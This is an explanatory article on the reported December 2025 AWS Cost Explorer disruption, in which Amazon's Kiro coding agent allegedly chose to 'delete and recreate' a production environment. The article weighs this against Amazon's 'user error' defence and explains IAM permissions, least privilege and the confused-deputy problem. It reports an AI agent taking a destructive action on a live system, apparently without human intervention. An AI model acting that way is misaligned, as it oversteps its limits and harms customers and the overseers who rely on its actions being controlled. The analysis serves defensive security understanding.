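# Amazon's "user error, not AI error" defence of its Kiro coding agent

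## The December 2025 disruption and the report about it

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending stopped working in one part of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error".

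The disruption was small, and the dispute over its cause has drawn far more attention. User error and AI error could both have contributed. An engineer may have had permissions that were too broad, and the agent may also have chosen badly among the actions those permissions allowed.

### AWS, Cost Explorer and Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power, storage, databases and hundreds of other services over the internet. It is the company's most profitable business, and GeekWire reported that it made $12.5 billion in operating income in the latest quarter available when the dispute broke out. AWS divides its infrastructure into 39 regions, two of them in mainland China. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* defines a region as a physical location where the company clusters data centres, in at least three isolated groups with their own power, cooling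 and security.

Chinese companies operate those two regions, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, and AWS China requires customers to open a separate account to use them. A customer with only the ordinary AWS account that works everywhere else cannot use either region and would have had no reason to notice a fault in one.

The disruption took down AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they have spent and on what, going back up to twelve months, and forecasts the next three. It does not run customers' software, so a shop with its website on AWS could have kept selling during the disruption, even if its finance department could not check its AWS spending. Cost Explorer is still part of production, meaning the live systems that customers use, as opposed to the copies that engineers keep for development and testing.

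AWS had released a preview of Kiro on 14 July 2025, five months before the disruption. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) described it as a development environment (the program in which software engineers write, test and compile code) with AI agents built in. A developer types a request, such as adding product reviews to an online shop, and Kiro turns it into a document of requirements, breaks that into tasks and passes the tasks to coding agents. An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, in pursuit of a goal a person has set. It can look at the result of a command and pick its next step, whereas an older kind of coding assistant proposes a few lines of text and leaves the developer to decide what to do with them.

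In November 2025 Amazon put Kiro on general release and added a command-line version, which engineers use by typing text commands, according to *One year of Kiro* by Deepak Singh, the Amazon vice-president who oversees developer tools and agents. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times's sources have said which version the engineers were using in December. By then Amazon was urging its own staff to use Kiro. An internal memo made it the company's "recommended AI-native development tool", according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the memo. The Financial Times's sources also said the company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI at least once a week, a target that TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* repeats.

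### What the Financial Times reported

The newspaper relied on four unnamed people "familiar with the matter". The Decoder summarises their account in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use, and Kiro determined that the best course was to delete and recreate the environment. A 13-hour interruption followed.

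An environment is the collection of servers, databases, network settings and permissions on which a piece of software runs. Cloud engineers commonly describe it in configuration files so that they can delete a broken copy and build a clean one from the files. On a test copy, this may well be the quickest repair, and it inconveniences nobody. In production, customers can lose the service until the rebuild is done, and any data without a backup may be lost permanently. The choice is less bizarre than it sounds, because deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary remedy that becomes harmful when applied to a live system.

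How much Kiro deleted is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says the agent deleted and recreated only "part of the working environment". This is narrower than the newspaper's phrase, and the entry does not explain the difference. It is also unclear how literally to take "decided". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* attributes the words about deleting and recreating to an anonymous source, so they are a person's description of the agent's behaviour and not, as far as anyone outside Amazon can tell, a line from its output. Kiro may have set out several repairs and argued for the most drastic one, or it may equally have run a command that replaced everything, without considering alternatives.

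The most critical remarks came from a senior AWS employee. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes this person as telling the newspaper, "We've already seen at least two production outages." The employee said that the engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The count includes a second incident, which involved a different Amazon tool and which Amazon says happened outside AWS. If the employee is right, nobody intervened between the agent's choice and its execution. The employee did not say in these remarks what the "issue" was. The employee called the outages foreseeable after the fact, but was in a position to know how engineers at AWS worked with such tools.

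The Financial Times also reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong and why. According to The Decoder, it covered an "outage of AWS cost management features". Amazon's public wording is "brief service interruption", and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company objects to calling such events outages. The postmortem is little evidence of how serious the event was, because Amazon says it reviews incidents this way whatever their effect on customers.

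How much the agreement of four sources adds depends on whether they learned what happened independently, which readers cannot check. Their agreement is strong evidence if they worked on the system or saw separate records of what Kiro did. If they all read the same postmortem, they amount to a single source, though probably a good one, since Amazon's own engineers would have written it.

### How large the disruption was

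Several outlets mentioned the December disruption alongside the AWS outage of October 2025, which the press usually says lasted 15 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, that outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The December interruption was nearly as long by the Financial Times's figure, but the two events are hard to compare in any other respect.

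The October failure began in the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Two copies of one program were updating the address records at the same time. The slower copy replaced a newer address plan with an out-of-date one. The faster copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan that had just gone live, and DynamoDB's address in the region stopped working. Customers and other AWS services could not open new connections to the database. AWS had trouble starting new servers for most of the following day, and failures spread to load balancing, sign-in and the company's support desk. Engadget lists Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo among the affected products, and Reuters adds Reddit and Roblox.

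In December, one service, which reports costs, failed in one region. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the failure. The senior employee called the event "small" and Amazon called it "extremely limited", and nobody in the dispute contends that it was large.

"One region" may slightly understate how many customers lost the tool. AWS launched its cost-management services in China with the endpoints (the addresses that programs contact to use a service) for both mainland regions in Ningxia, according to AWS China's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020). The only Cost Explorer endpoint listed in AWS China's *Billing and Payment* is also in Ningxia. If this was still the setup in December 2025, the affected region was probably Ningxia, and customers in Beijing may have lost access too. This is an inference from documentation, as Amazon has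 named neither region.

AWS published a detailed public account of the October outage but none of the December one. It promises a public summary when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", for instance when a significant share of a service's infrastructure fails or a site loses all power. It has published eighteen since 2011. A fault in a single billing tool in China would not obviously qualify, so the lack of a summary is no sign of concealment. But outsiders have only press reports and Amazon's replies for the December outage, rather than an hour-by-hour technical history like the one for October.

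### Timeline

- **14 July 2025:** AWS releases Kiro as a preview.
- **19–20 October 2025:** The DynamoDB failure disrupts services around the world.
- **November 2025:** Kiro goes on general release, and Reuters reports the memo recommending it to Amazon's engineers.
- **Mid-December 2025:** Cost Explorer fails in one mainland China region. The AI Incident Database files the event under 15 December but marks the date as approximate.
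- **19 February 2026:** The Financial Times publishes its report late in the day, US time. It was already Friday the 20th in London, which is why some accounts give the later date.
- **20 February 2026:** Amazon publishes "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI" (from here on, the February statement).

On 18 March, Fortune (2026) was still reporting both the newspaper's account and Amazon's "user error" explanation.

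### What is agreed, what rests on unnamed sources, and what is missing

Amazon accepts that the disruption happened. Its spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the event interrupted "a single service used for cost management" in one of the two mainland China regions. The company also accepts that an AI tool played some part, since it called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which largely matches the account of the newspaper's sources, who described engineers who could make changes without a second person's approval.

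The only sources for the deletion are unnamed employees. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it in its statement. The 13-hour figure also comes only from unnamed employees; Amazon calls the event "brief" and has given no figure. The claim that engineers let the agent work without intervening comes from the senior employee. None of this in itself makes the claims doubtful, and people who describe an employer's internal failures to a newspaper usually have good reason to stay anonymous. But no published document supports their account of the deletion.

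Documents that could support or refute Amazon's defence exist, or very probably did. Amazon has not released the postmortem. Nobody has published the prompt the engineers gave Kiro, which would show whether they had asked for a rebuild or only for the repair of some smaller fault. The public record also lacks the command log, whatever Kiro wrote about its reasons before it acted, the settings that governed when it had to ask for consent, and the exact permissions of the AWS role it worked under (an identity with a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session). Amazon has not said when the disruption started and ended, or how many customers found Cost Explorer unavailable.

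The log and the consent settings would matter most in establishing whether an engineer approved the deletion. Kiro may have proposed deleting the environment, and an engineer, perhaps in a hurry, may have agreed. Or Kiro may have deleted it without giving any engineer a chance to refuse. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" favours the second possibility. Amazon has stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but it has not said whether Kiro did so in this case.

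## What Amazon's statement claims and what it leaves out

Amazon answered the Financial Times in a reply to the newspaper, in emails and comments to other outlets, and in the February statement on its own website. Each time it made nearly the same central claim, that a person's mistake with access controls caused the disruption and AI did not. Its other assertions varied, and the much-quoted "coincidence" remark does not appear in the February statement.

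### Three versions of one answer

Only extracts of Amazon's first reply are public. The Financial Times quoted the company as saying, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". It also quoted Amazon as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon may have made other claims that the article left out.

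The Decoder printed the emailed version in full. A spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", placed the event in one of the two mainland China regions, and ended by saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechRadar and CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quote matching text. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* and Computerworld's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) quote a further sentence, in which Amazon says an engineer was using a role with overly broad permissions. CRN attributes the "coincidence" remark to AWS as well, but only in paraphrase, and may have taken it from the Financial Times.

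The February statement is 252 words long by The Stack's count, and Kiro's name appears only in the title. In the body, Amazon repeats the claim about access controls and adds that no customer inquired about the interruption and that the Financial Times's claim about a second event is "entirely false". It leaves out how Kiro asks for authorisation. GeekWire observed that the post largely restates a defence the newspaper had already printed, which is fair for the core of the defence. But the body of the post says AI was not the cause without mentioning that an AI tool was in use.

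On its website, Amazon says that its Correction of Error process, its standard internal review of failures, lets it learn from any incident "(just like this one)". The version of the statement that Engadget published lacks those four words. By including them, Amazon comes close to confirming that it wrote up the December disruption internally, as the Financial Times had reported.

Accounts also differ on the date of the post. Amazon published it on 20 February, US time, but some accounts give the 21st. Seattle-based GeekWire reported that it went up on the afternoon of Friday the 20th. The post also refers to the newspaper's reporting "yesterday", which fits a report that appeared late on the 19th. The later date seems to come mostly from websites that added the statement to existing stories the next day. Engadget dated its update 21 February, and Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down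 By Its AI Coding Bot?* has a note marked "2/21" that still gives Friday as the day Amazon published. Time zones may explain the rest, since Friday afternoon in Seattle is already Saturday in China.

### The seven claims

Across the three versions Amazon makes seven claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Reply to the Financial Times | Emails and comments to other outlets | February statement |
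|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A misconfigured role caused the disruption | "A user access control issue" | "Misconfigured access controls" | "A misconfigured role" |
| 2. AI was not the cause | "Not AI error" | "Not AI" | "Not AI as the story claims" |
| 3. The same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action | Yes, with "coincidence" | Yes, in the email to Computerworld | Yes, without "coincidence" |
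| 4. Amazon has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools | Yes, in paraphrase | No | No |
| 5. Kiro asks before acting, by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. The impact was tiny and no customer inquired | Only that it was tiny | Only that it was tiny | Yes |
| 7. No second event affected AWS | No; a second incident affected no "customer facing AWS service" | Yes, in a later comment to GeekWire | Yes |

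Amazon treats claims 1 and 2 as one, as if a misconfigured role meant that AI could not also be a cause. The role's settings could prove claim 1 but not claim 2, which also depends on what Kiro did with the permissions.

It is also unclear who made the "user error". If the role was misconfigured, the mistake belongs to whoever set its permissions. But a spokesperson attributed the error to the engineer using the role, telling Computerworld, "The human was confused by what privileges that they had." On this account, the engineer believed those privileges were narrower than they were. Amazon has not said whether one person made both mistakes or two people made one each. An engineer who inherits a badly configured role from a colleague has done much less wrong than one who configured it.

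The meaning of claim 3 depends on what "the same issue" refers to. If the issue is a role with too many permissions, the claim is true but rather trivial, since a role can be too broad whatever tool the engineer uses. If the issue is the loss of Cost Explorer, Amazon is making the stronger claim that a person working by hand, or with an older tool, could have caused the same disruption. That may also be true, but how likely it was depends on what Kiro did, which Amazon has not described. In the February statement, the phrase comes directly after "a misconfigured role", which favours the weaker reading.

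The fourth claim is more about AI tools in general than about December. The newspaper paraphrased Amazon as saying it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A company can truthfully say this after a careful comparison or because it has never made one, and the article gives no figures that would show which. The claim also covers only how often mistakes happen, not how much damage each one does. Amazon did not repeat it in the February statement.

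Claim 5 describes Kiro's default behaviour. CRN took it to mean that the AI "did not bypass human engineers", but that does not follow. Amazon said in the same email that users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the default may not have applied in December.

Amazon has been consistent about the size of the disruption, and the absence of customer inquiries is modest evidence that it was small. But customers who find a billing page unavailable may try again the next day instead of contacting Amazon. Amazon also does not say whether its count includes inquiries sent to the Chinese operators of the two mainland regions.

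Amazon changed how it described the location. In the emails, the disruption affected "one of our two Regions in Mainland China"; in the February statement, it affected "one of our 39 Geographic Regions around the world". Both are accurate, but a customer in China could see from the first that half of the regions there had a problem, whereas most readers of the second would see that nearly all of AWS was fine. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objected to the second wording in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). He wrote that Cost Explorer had failed for the "entire partition", the separate part of AWS that contains both mainland regions. Quinn gives no source for this, though it fits the AWS China documentation, which lists only one endpoint for the tool, in Ningxia.

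For its own website, Amazon chose the description that has the larger denominator and doesn't name the country. Calling the new wording concealment would be a stretch, because the Financial Times had already reported that the disruption was in mainland China, and Palyekar and colleagues attributed both descriptions to Amazon's spokesperson in a single story on 20 February.

### The second event

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud unit had suffered "at least two outages" involving its own AI tools. The Kiro disruption was the later one, and three employees told the newspaper that the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that Amazon's engineers had used to help write code before Kiro. According to the report, the changes did not need a second person's approval in either case. The newspaper did not say what had failed in the earlier incident or for how long, and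 dated it only to "recent months". Palyekar and colleagues, summarising the report for Reuters, placed both outages in December, but the Financial Times had dated only the Kiro disruption to that month.

In its first reply, Amazon did not dispute that there had been two incidents. It said that both were user error ("in both instances") and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The remark about coincidence refers to "AI tools" in the plural, so Amazon may have meant it to cover both incidents, in which case it was claiming two coincidences within a few months.

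The emailed statement is harder to interpret. It describes one event, the failure of Cost Explorer, but then says Amazon introduced safeguards "following these events". The plural could be left over from an answer about two incidents, or it could be a slip. Amazon's earlier reply to the Financial Times tied the safeguards only to "the December incident".

Amazon's February statement said: "The Financial Times' claim that a second event impacted AWS is entirely false." After the post went up, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside the AWS business. "Entirely false" therefore applies only to the claim that the event involved AWS, which explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier phrase "in both instances".

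This explanation makes the two answers compatible, since a failure elsewhere in Amazon could leave every customer-facing AWS service untouched. But the first answer was oddly worded. Someone who knew that the event had nothing to do with AWS could have said so, and "customer facing" suggests an internal AWS system that customers never see. Perhaps the person who replied to the newspaper did not yet know where the event took place, or perhaps the reporters asked about harm to AWS customers and Amazon answered only that question.

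The Financial Times did not withdraw the claim. In March 2026 it reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that AWS had suffered "at least two incidents" linked to AI coding assistants. It again printed Amazon's line about customer-facing services and left out the later denial. "Incidents" is a softer word than "outages", but the paper may not have meant to weaken its claim.

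Neither side has published evidence that settles where the second event happened. The senior AWS employee's statement that "we" had seen at least two outages supports the newspaper if "we" meant AWS, but not if it meant Amazon as a whole. If Amazon is right, the Financial Times made a mistake that AWS's customers had reason to care about, because it told them that the company running their systems had failed twice in this way. The correction does much less to support Amazon's broader defence, because Amazon would still have had two failures in a few months in which its engineers were using its AI tools.

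### Whether Amazon has confirmed the deletion

In its February statement, Amazon does not address the most serious allegation in the original report, that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment. The company also does not mention the engineer's prompt, any approval or the role's exact permissions.

As TechTarget noted, Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion. But Computerworld's 24 February article opens by reporting that AWS had confirmed, "for the first time", that one of its AI systems deleted and recreated an environment, shutting down part of the service for about 13 hours. If that is right, the evidence for both the deletion and the duration comes from the company as well as from unnamed employees.

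TechTarget was describing the published statement, whereas Computerworld also had an email from AWS and an interview with a spokesperson, so they could both be correct. But none of Computerworld's quotations from AWS mention a deletion, an environment or a length of time. The email covers Kiro's default settings and the overly broad role, and the interview quotations cover the engineer's confusion about privileges. The article later criticises AWS for failing to confirm that the system had decided to delete and recreate an environment. This criticism is about the February statement and need not contradict the article's opening, but the article never shows AWS giving that confirmation.

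Computerworld paraphrases the spokesperson as arguing that the user error was not "the approved system request" but the engineer's misunderstanding of their own privileges. Taken literally, this means that Kiro asked for something and an engineer agreed, which is more than Amazon has said anywhere else. It is also hard to reconcile with the senior employee's statement that engineers let the AI work "without intervention", unless the employee meant that nobody examined the request properly. But the wording is the journalist's, and AWS would not tell Computerworld what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied. Computerworld guesses that Kiro asked a vague question about cleaning up the environment and that the engineer said yes.

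The spokesperson may have confirmed the deletion in a part of the interview that the article does not quote. It seems somewhat more likely that the spokesperson discussed the incident without disputing the deletion, and the journalist took this as confirmation. An on-the-record admission would have been the most newsworthy sentence in the piece, so the journalist would probably have quoted it.

Later accounts do not resolve the matter. The AI Incident Database's entry, created in April 2026, still says that the deletion "reportedly" happened and that Amazon disputes it. The five reports it lists do not include Computerworld's article, so its editors may not have considered the supposed confirmation. Quinn states as fact that Kiro carried out a "CloudFormation teardown-and-replace" (CloudFormation is the AWS service that builds environments from configuration files). This is more technical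 detail than the Financial Times gave, and Quinn gives no source for it.

Amazon's silence on whether Kiro deleted anything is some evidence that it did. The company published its February statement specifically to correct the Financial Times, and directly contradicted the newspaper on the cause and on the second event. This was unusual. Quinn could recall no earlier case of AWS publishing such a post over a routine disruption, though Amazon did it again in March over failures on its shopping site. If Kiro had deleted nothing, Amazon could presumably have established this from its own records, and no other correction would have damaged the story as much.

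Amazon could have left the deletion out for innocent reasons. Companies avoid repeating embarrassing phrases on their own websites, and the newspaper's account may have been right in outline but wrong in some detail that Amazon did not want to dispute in public. These reasons explain why Amazon might decline to discuss a real deletion, but they are much less convincing as reasons for leaving a false report of one uncorrected. Amazon's own explanation also implies that someone or something used the excess permissions to do damage, because a role that is too broad does not interrupt a service until it is used. Kiro therefore probably did delete at least part of the environment, although Amazon does not say so in any published quotation.

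## How an engineer's permissions become the agent's

The "misconfigured access controls" that Amazon blames are policies, short files that list the actions an identity may take and the resources it may take them on. Every action on AWS, whether a person clicks a button or a program runs a command, is sent as a request that AWS checks against these policies. A careless line in one of them can let an engineer, and any agent the engineer is using, delete things that nobody meant them to touch.

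### How AWS decides on a request

An engineer who works through a role goes through four steps.

1. The engineer asks AWS to let them assume the role. AWS agrees only if the role's trust policy, which lists who may take it on, covers that engineer.
2. AWS issues temporary credentials. These are a pair of keys and a session token, and they stop working after a set time, such as an hour.
3. A program on the engineer's computer uses the credentials to sign a request, such as one to delete a particular database, and sends it.
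4. AWS checks that the credentials are genuine, gathers the policies that apply, and allows or denies the action.

A person who assumes a role temporarily gives up their original permissions and gets the role's instead, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. An engineer with few permissions can therefore gain broad ones for an hour by assuming a role that grants too much.

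The fourth step has an order of its own, which AWS (2025) sets out in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*. AWS denies everything by default. It first searches all the relevant policies for an explicit denial, and a single one ends the matter. If there is none, the action needs an explicit permission at each of several layers. An organisation-wide limit sets the most that any identity in an account can do. The role's own policy grants the permissions. A permissions boundary is a ceiling that a security team can place on a role, and a session policy is a further restriction for a single session. AWS skips the boundary or the session policy if nobody has set one. As a formula, with ∩ meaning "allowed by both":

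effective permissions = (role's policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation-wide limit) − explicit denials

The formula is a simplification because some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies. Within one account, an action can go ahead if either the role's policy or the resource's policy allows it, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. A resource's policy can also grant access directly to one session, and then only an explicit denial or an organisation-wide limit can block that access. AWS documents the same exception for its China regions, where the December disruption happened.

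Amazon has not said which mistake it means by a "misconfigured role". The role's policy may have allowed deletion everywhere instead of in one place, the role may have lacked a boundary it needed, or its trust policy may have allowed access to an engineer who should never have had it. In each case AWS's checks would have worked as designed, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have suggested that Kiro bypassed them.

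### Why AWS sees one identity

Kiro has no AWS role of its own unless someone creates one for it. AWS explained in April 2026, in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, that coding assistants such as Kiro usually run on the developer's machine and take their credentials from it. If the engineer has already assumed a role there, Kiro's commands can run with the same credentials as the engineer's. Kiro's documentation, *Privacy and security*, warns that the agent may have access to AWS credentials stored on the machine.

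Unnamed Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company regarded its AI tools as "an extension of an operator" and let them do whatever the person using them could do. Their description is credible because it matches how the product ordinarily works. It also fits Amazon's own account, in which the engineer was using a role with excess permissions.

When AWS refuses to delete something, its error message does not show whether a person or a program issued the command. In the example published by Classmethod (2024), a Japanese cloud consultancy, the "user" is a role followed by the name of a session. Access-control specialists call such an identity a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". An engineer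 and an agent who share a role are one principal, so AWS cannot apply different rules to them.

AWS has since given its customers a partial way to separate an agent's permissions from those of the developer using it. In March 2026, AWS explained in *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* that it now marks requests that reach it through certain connectors for AI agents. A policy can use the mark to let a developer delete a file but refuse the same deletion when the developer's agent requests it. But Kiro can also run ordinary typed commands, which go straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and without the mark. AWS acknowledged in its April guidance that only the limits on the role itself can restrict those commands.

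### One role, two sessions

The following example is invented, since Amazon has not published the role's policy or confirmed what Kiro deleted. It uses CloudFormation, which calls each set of resources that it manages together a stack. Suppose a team has a test stack called `report-test` and a production stack called `report-live`, and its engineers use a role with this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
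  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": [
      "cloudformation:DescribeStacks",
      "cloudformation:CreateStack",
      "cloudformation:DeleteStack"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The asterisk after "Resource" stands for every stack in the account. An engineer who assumes this role and then starts Kiro has given the agent the power to delete any of them. The engineer could instead assume the same role with a session policy and give Kiro only the resulting credentials:

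```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudformation:DescribeStacks",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "cloudformation:CreateStack",
        "cloudformation:UpdateStack",
        "cloudformation:DeleteStack"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudformation:us-east-1:111122223333:stack/report-test/*"
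    }
  ]
}
```

The long string at the end identifies the test stack by region, account number and name. If no other policy applies, four commands give these results:

| Command | Full role | Narrowed session |
|---|---|---|
| `describe-stacks --stack-name report-live` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| `delete-stack --stack-name report-test` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| `delete-stack --stack-name report-live` | Succeeds | Fails |
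| `update-stack --stack-name report-test` | Fails | Fails |

Under the full role, AWS accepts the third command, which deletes a production stack, without checking whether the deletion is sensible. In the narrowed session, the agent can make the same bad choice, but AWS refuses the command and the stack keeps running. The fourth command fails in both cases because the role does not allow updates, and a session policy cannot add a permission that the role lacks.

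Whoever deletes a stack may also need permission to delete its contents, such as the storage bucket in KodeKloud's *Demo Creating a custom permission policy Delete a stack*. CloudFormation can also act on the engineer's behalf through a separate service role, as AWS describes in its advice on CloudFormation policies. In that case, an engineer who has no permission to delete a database directly may still be able to destroy it by deleting its stack. An engineer could therefore innocently underestimate what they are able to delete, though nobody has said that this happened in December.

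A single asterisk can undo the narrowing. Classmethod tested a policy that allowed the deletion of one named stack, and AWS refused to delete another with a similar name. Classmethod then tried a version with an asterisk after the name, which extends the permission to every stack whose name begins the same way. In the example above, changing `report-test` to `report*` would again give the agent access to the production stack.

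According to AWS's April guidance, users of ready-made assistants such as Kiro cannot make the agent restrict its own session for each task, so they have to choose a suitable role before it starts. AWS recommends creating narrower roles specifically for agents. A permissions boundary on such a role protects against a mistake in the role's policy, but not against an engineer using a different role. If the engineer's broader credentials are still on the machine, Kiro may be able to find and use them. For sensitive work, Kiro's documentation suggests removing AWS credentials from the environment when they are not needed.

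### The engineer's mistaken belief

An AWS spokesperson told Computerworld, for *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, that the engineer had believed their privileges were narrower than they were. This is an easy mistake to make, because a missing permission produces an error message as soon as someone needs it, while an excess one can go unnoticed until someone uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same asymmetry in 1975. Engineers also cannot always look up their effective permissions, which depend on several policies that different people may control. AWS advises users who want to know whether an organisation-wide limit is blocking them to ask an administrator. An engineer who wrongly assumed that such a limit protected production might have found out only when a deletion went through.

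Amazon's own wording implies that whoever defined the role was more at fault than the engineer. The engineer's mistaken belief about the role added no permissions to it, and AWS would have refused the harmful action if the role had been as narrow as the engineer thought. The engineer probably contributed by giving an agent credentials without checking what they allowed, but it is reasonable to rely on a limit that ought to be there, as engineers constantly do.

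The engineer would deserve more of the blame if they had picked a powerful production role when a weaker one would have done. But that role might have been configured correctly for its purpose, and Amazon says the role was misconfigured. If the engineer also wrote the role's policy, which Amazon has not ruled out, either mistake would be the engineer's. Otherwise, "user error" is a poor description of giving an identity permissions it should not have had, because the person who granted them may not have been using Kiro.

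Computerworld understood AWS to be arguing that the engineer might have been more careful if they had known what privileges the agent had. That is plausible, and it suggests that the engineer was counting on the role's limits to contain whatever Kiro did. AWS's April guidance warns against letting agents inherit developers' credentials, which makes such reliance dangerous. Those credentials often carry broad permissions because the company trusts a person's judgement to prevent accidents, and an agent "operates without that judgment at machine speed". So the same role can be acceptable for an experienced engineer and too broad for that engineer's agent.

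Some engineers would say the role was too broad for anyone. Kyler Middleton, principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget, "Engineers should generally not have the ability to run commands in production regardless." Middleton added that this much access needed peer review, "AI or not". This partly supports Amazon, since Middleton blamed the access rather than the tool. But it suggests a problem larger than one faulty role, because Middleton was questioning AWS engineers' access to production in general.

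A complete ban would be impractical, because someone must be able to repair a production system when the usual tools fail. AWS's advice to its own customers is close to Middleton's position. Its *Sample identity-based policies for CloudFormation* includes a rule that lets only one privileged identity in an organisation update or delete a given production stack. AWS recommends that this identity be used by a deployment pipeline, an automated system that applies changes in a fixed way. Neither an engineer nor an agent with the engineer's credentials could then delete the stack with a single command.

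### Least privilege and ambient authority

The general principle behind this advice is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody is attacking the system. Because it covers programs as well as users, a role that suits an engineer's whole job can still violate least privilege when an agent uses it for one small part of that job.

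Agents make least privilege harder to apply, because the permissions a job requires depend on how the agent decides to do it. An engineer might ask Kiro to repair a fault that one changed setting would fix, and Kiro might choose to rebuild everything, which requires permission to delete. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes first choosing the plan that needs the least authority among those that would do the job, then granting only that authority. Under this rule, Kiro's choice of a plan that involved deletion would not by itself have justified permission to delete.

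In practice, few organisations come close. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code, with a common kind of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access, even if the user wanted help with only one.

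Part of the difficulty is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter, so that nobody has to choose a key. AWS credentials on a developer's machine work partly like this. The engineer selects a role, and every command can then use every permission in that role. An agent that runs `delete-stack` does not have to present a special permission to delete, and the engineer may never have thought about having one.

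### Whether Kiro was a confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts with authority from more than one source. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers let the compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for some optional output. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the records.

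The compiler had one authority from the user and another from its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for which purpose. Kiro does not fit this description well. As far as anyone outside Amazon knows, it had only the engineer's authority, and no outsider tricked it into misusing that. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as a program that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority, which would exclude Kiro unless new facts emerge.

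Hardy mentions a companion problem that fits better. Anyone who runs a program in such a system gives it their own authority, which is what makes a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) possible. The engineer gave Kiro authority in the same way. Kiro was not a malicious program, but a program that follows a bad plan can do the same damage.

Hardy's answer to the question "Who is to blame?" is also the closest precedent for Amazon's defence. He argued that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler its extra licence, so the fault lay in the permissions. But the compiler wrote to the billing file because the user told it to, whereas Kiro, if the Financial Times's sources are right, chose deletion itself as the best course. Hardy's reason for clearing the compiler therefore does not automatically clear Kiro.

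Hardy's remedy applies more easily to agents. He wanted programs to receive a capability, a kind of token that identifies one resource and authorises its use. The compiler would have had one capability for the statistics file and another from the user for the output file. An agent with a capability for a single faulty component could still break that component, but not the rest of the environment. The narrowed session in the example above is a rough version of the same idea.

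### Giving agents identities of their own

Researchers had begun to propose separate identities for agents well before the disruption. In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* argued that any service an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and what that person has permitted it to do. An agent that borrows an engineer's credentials gives AWS none of this information except the role and whatever the session's name reveals.

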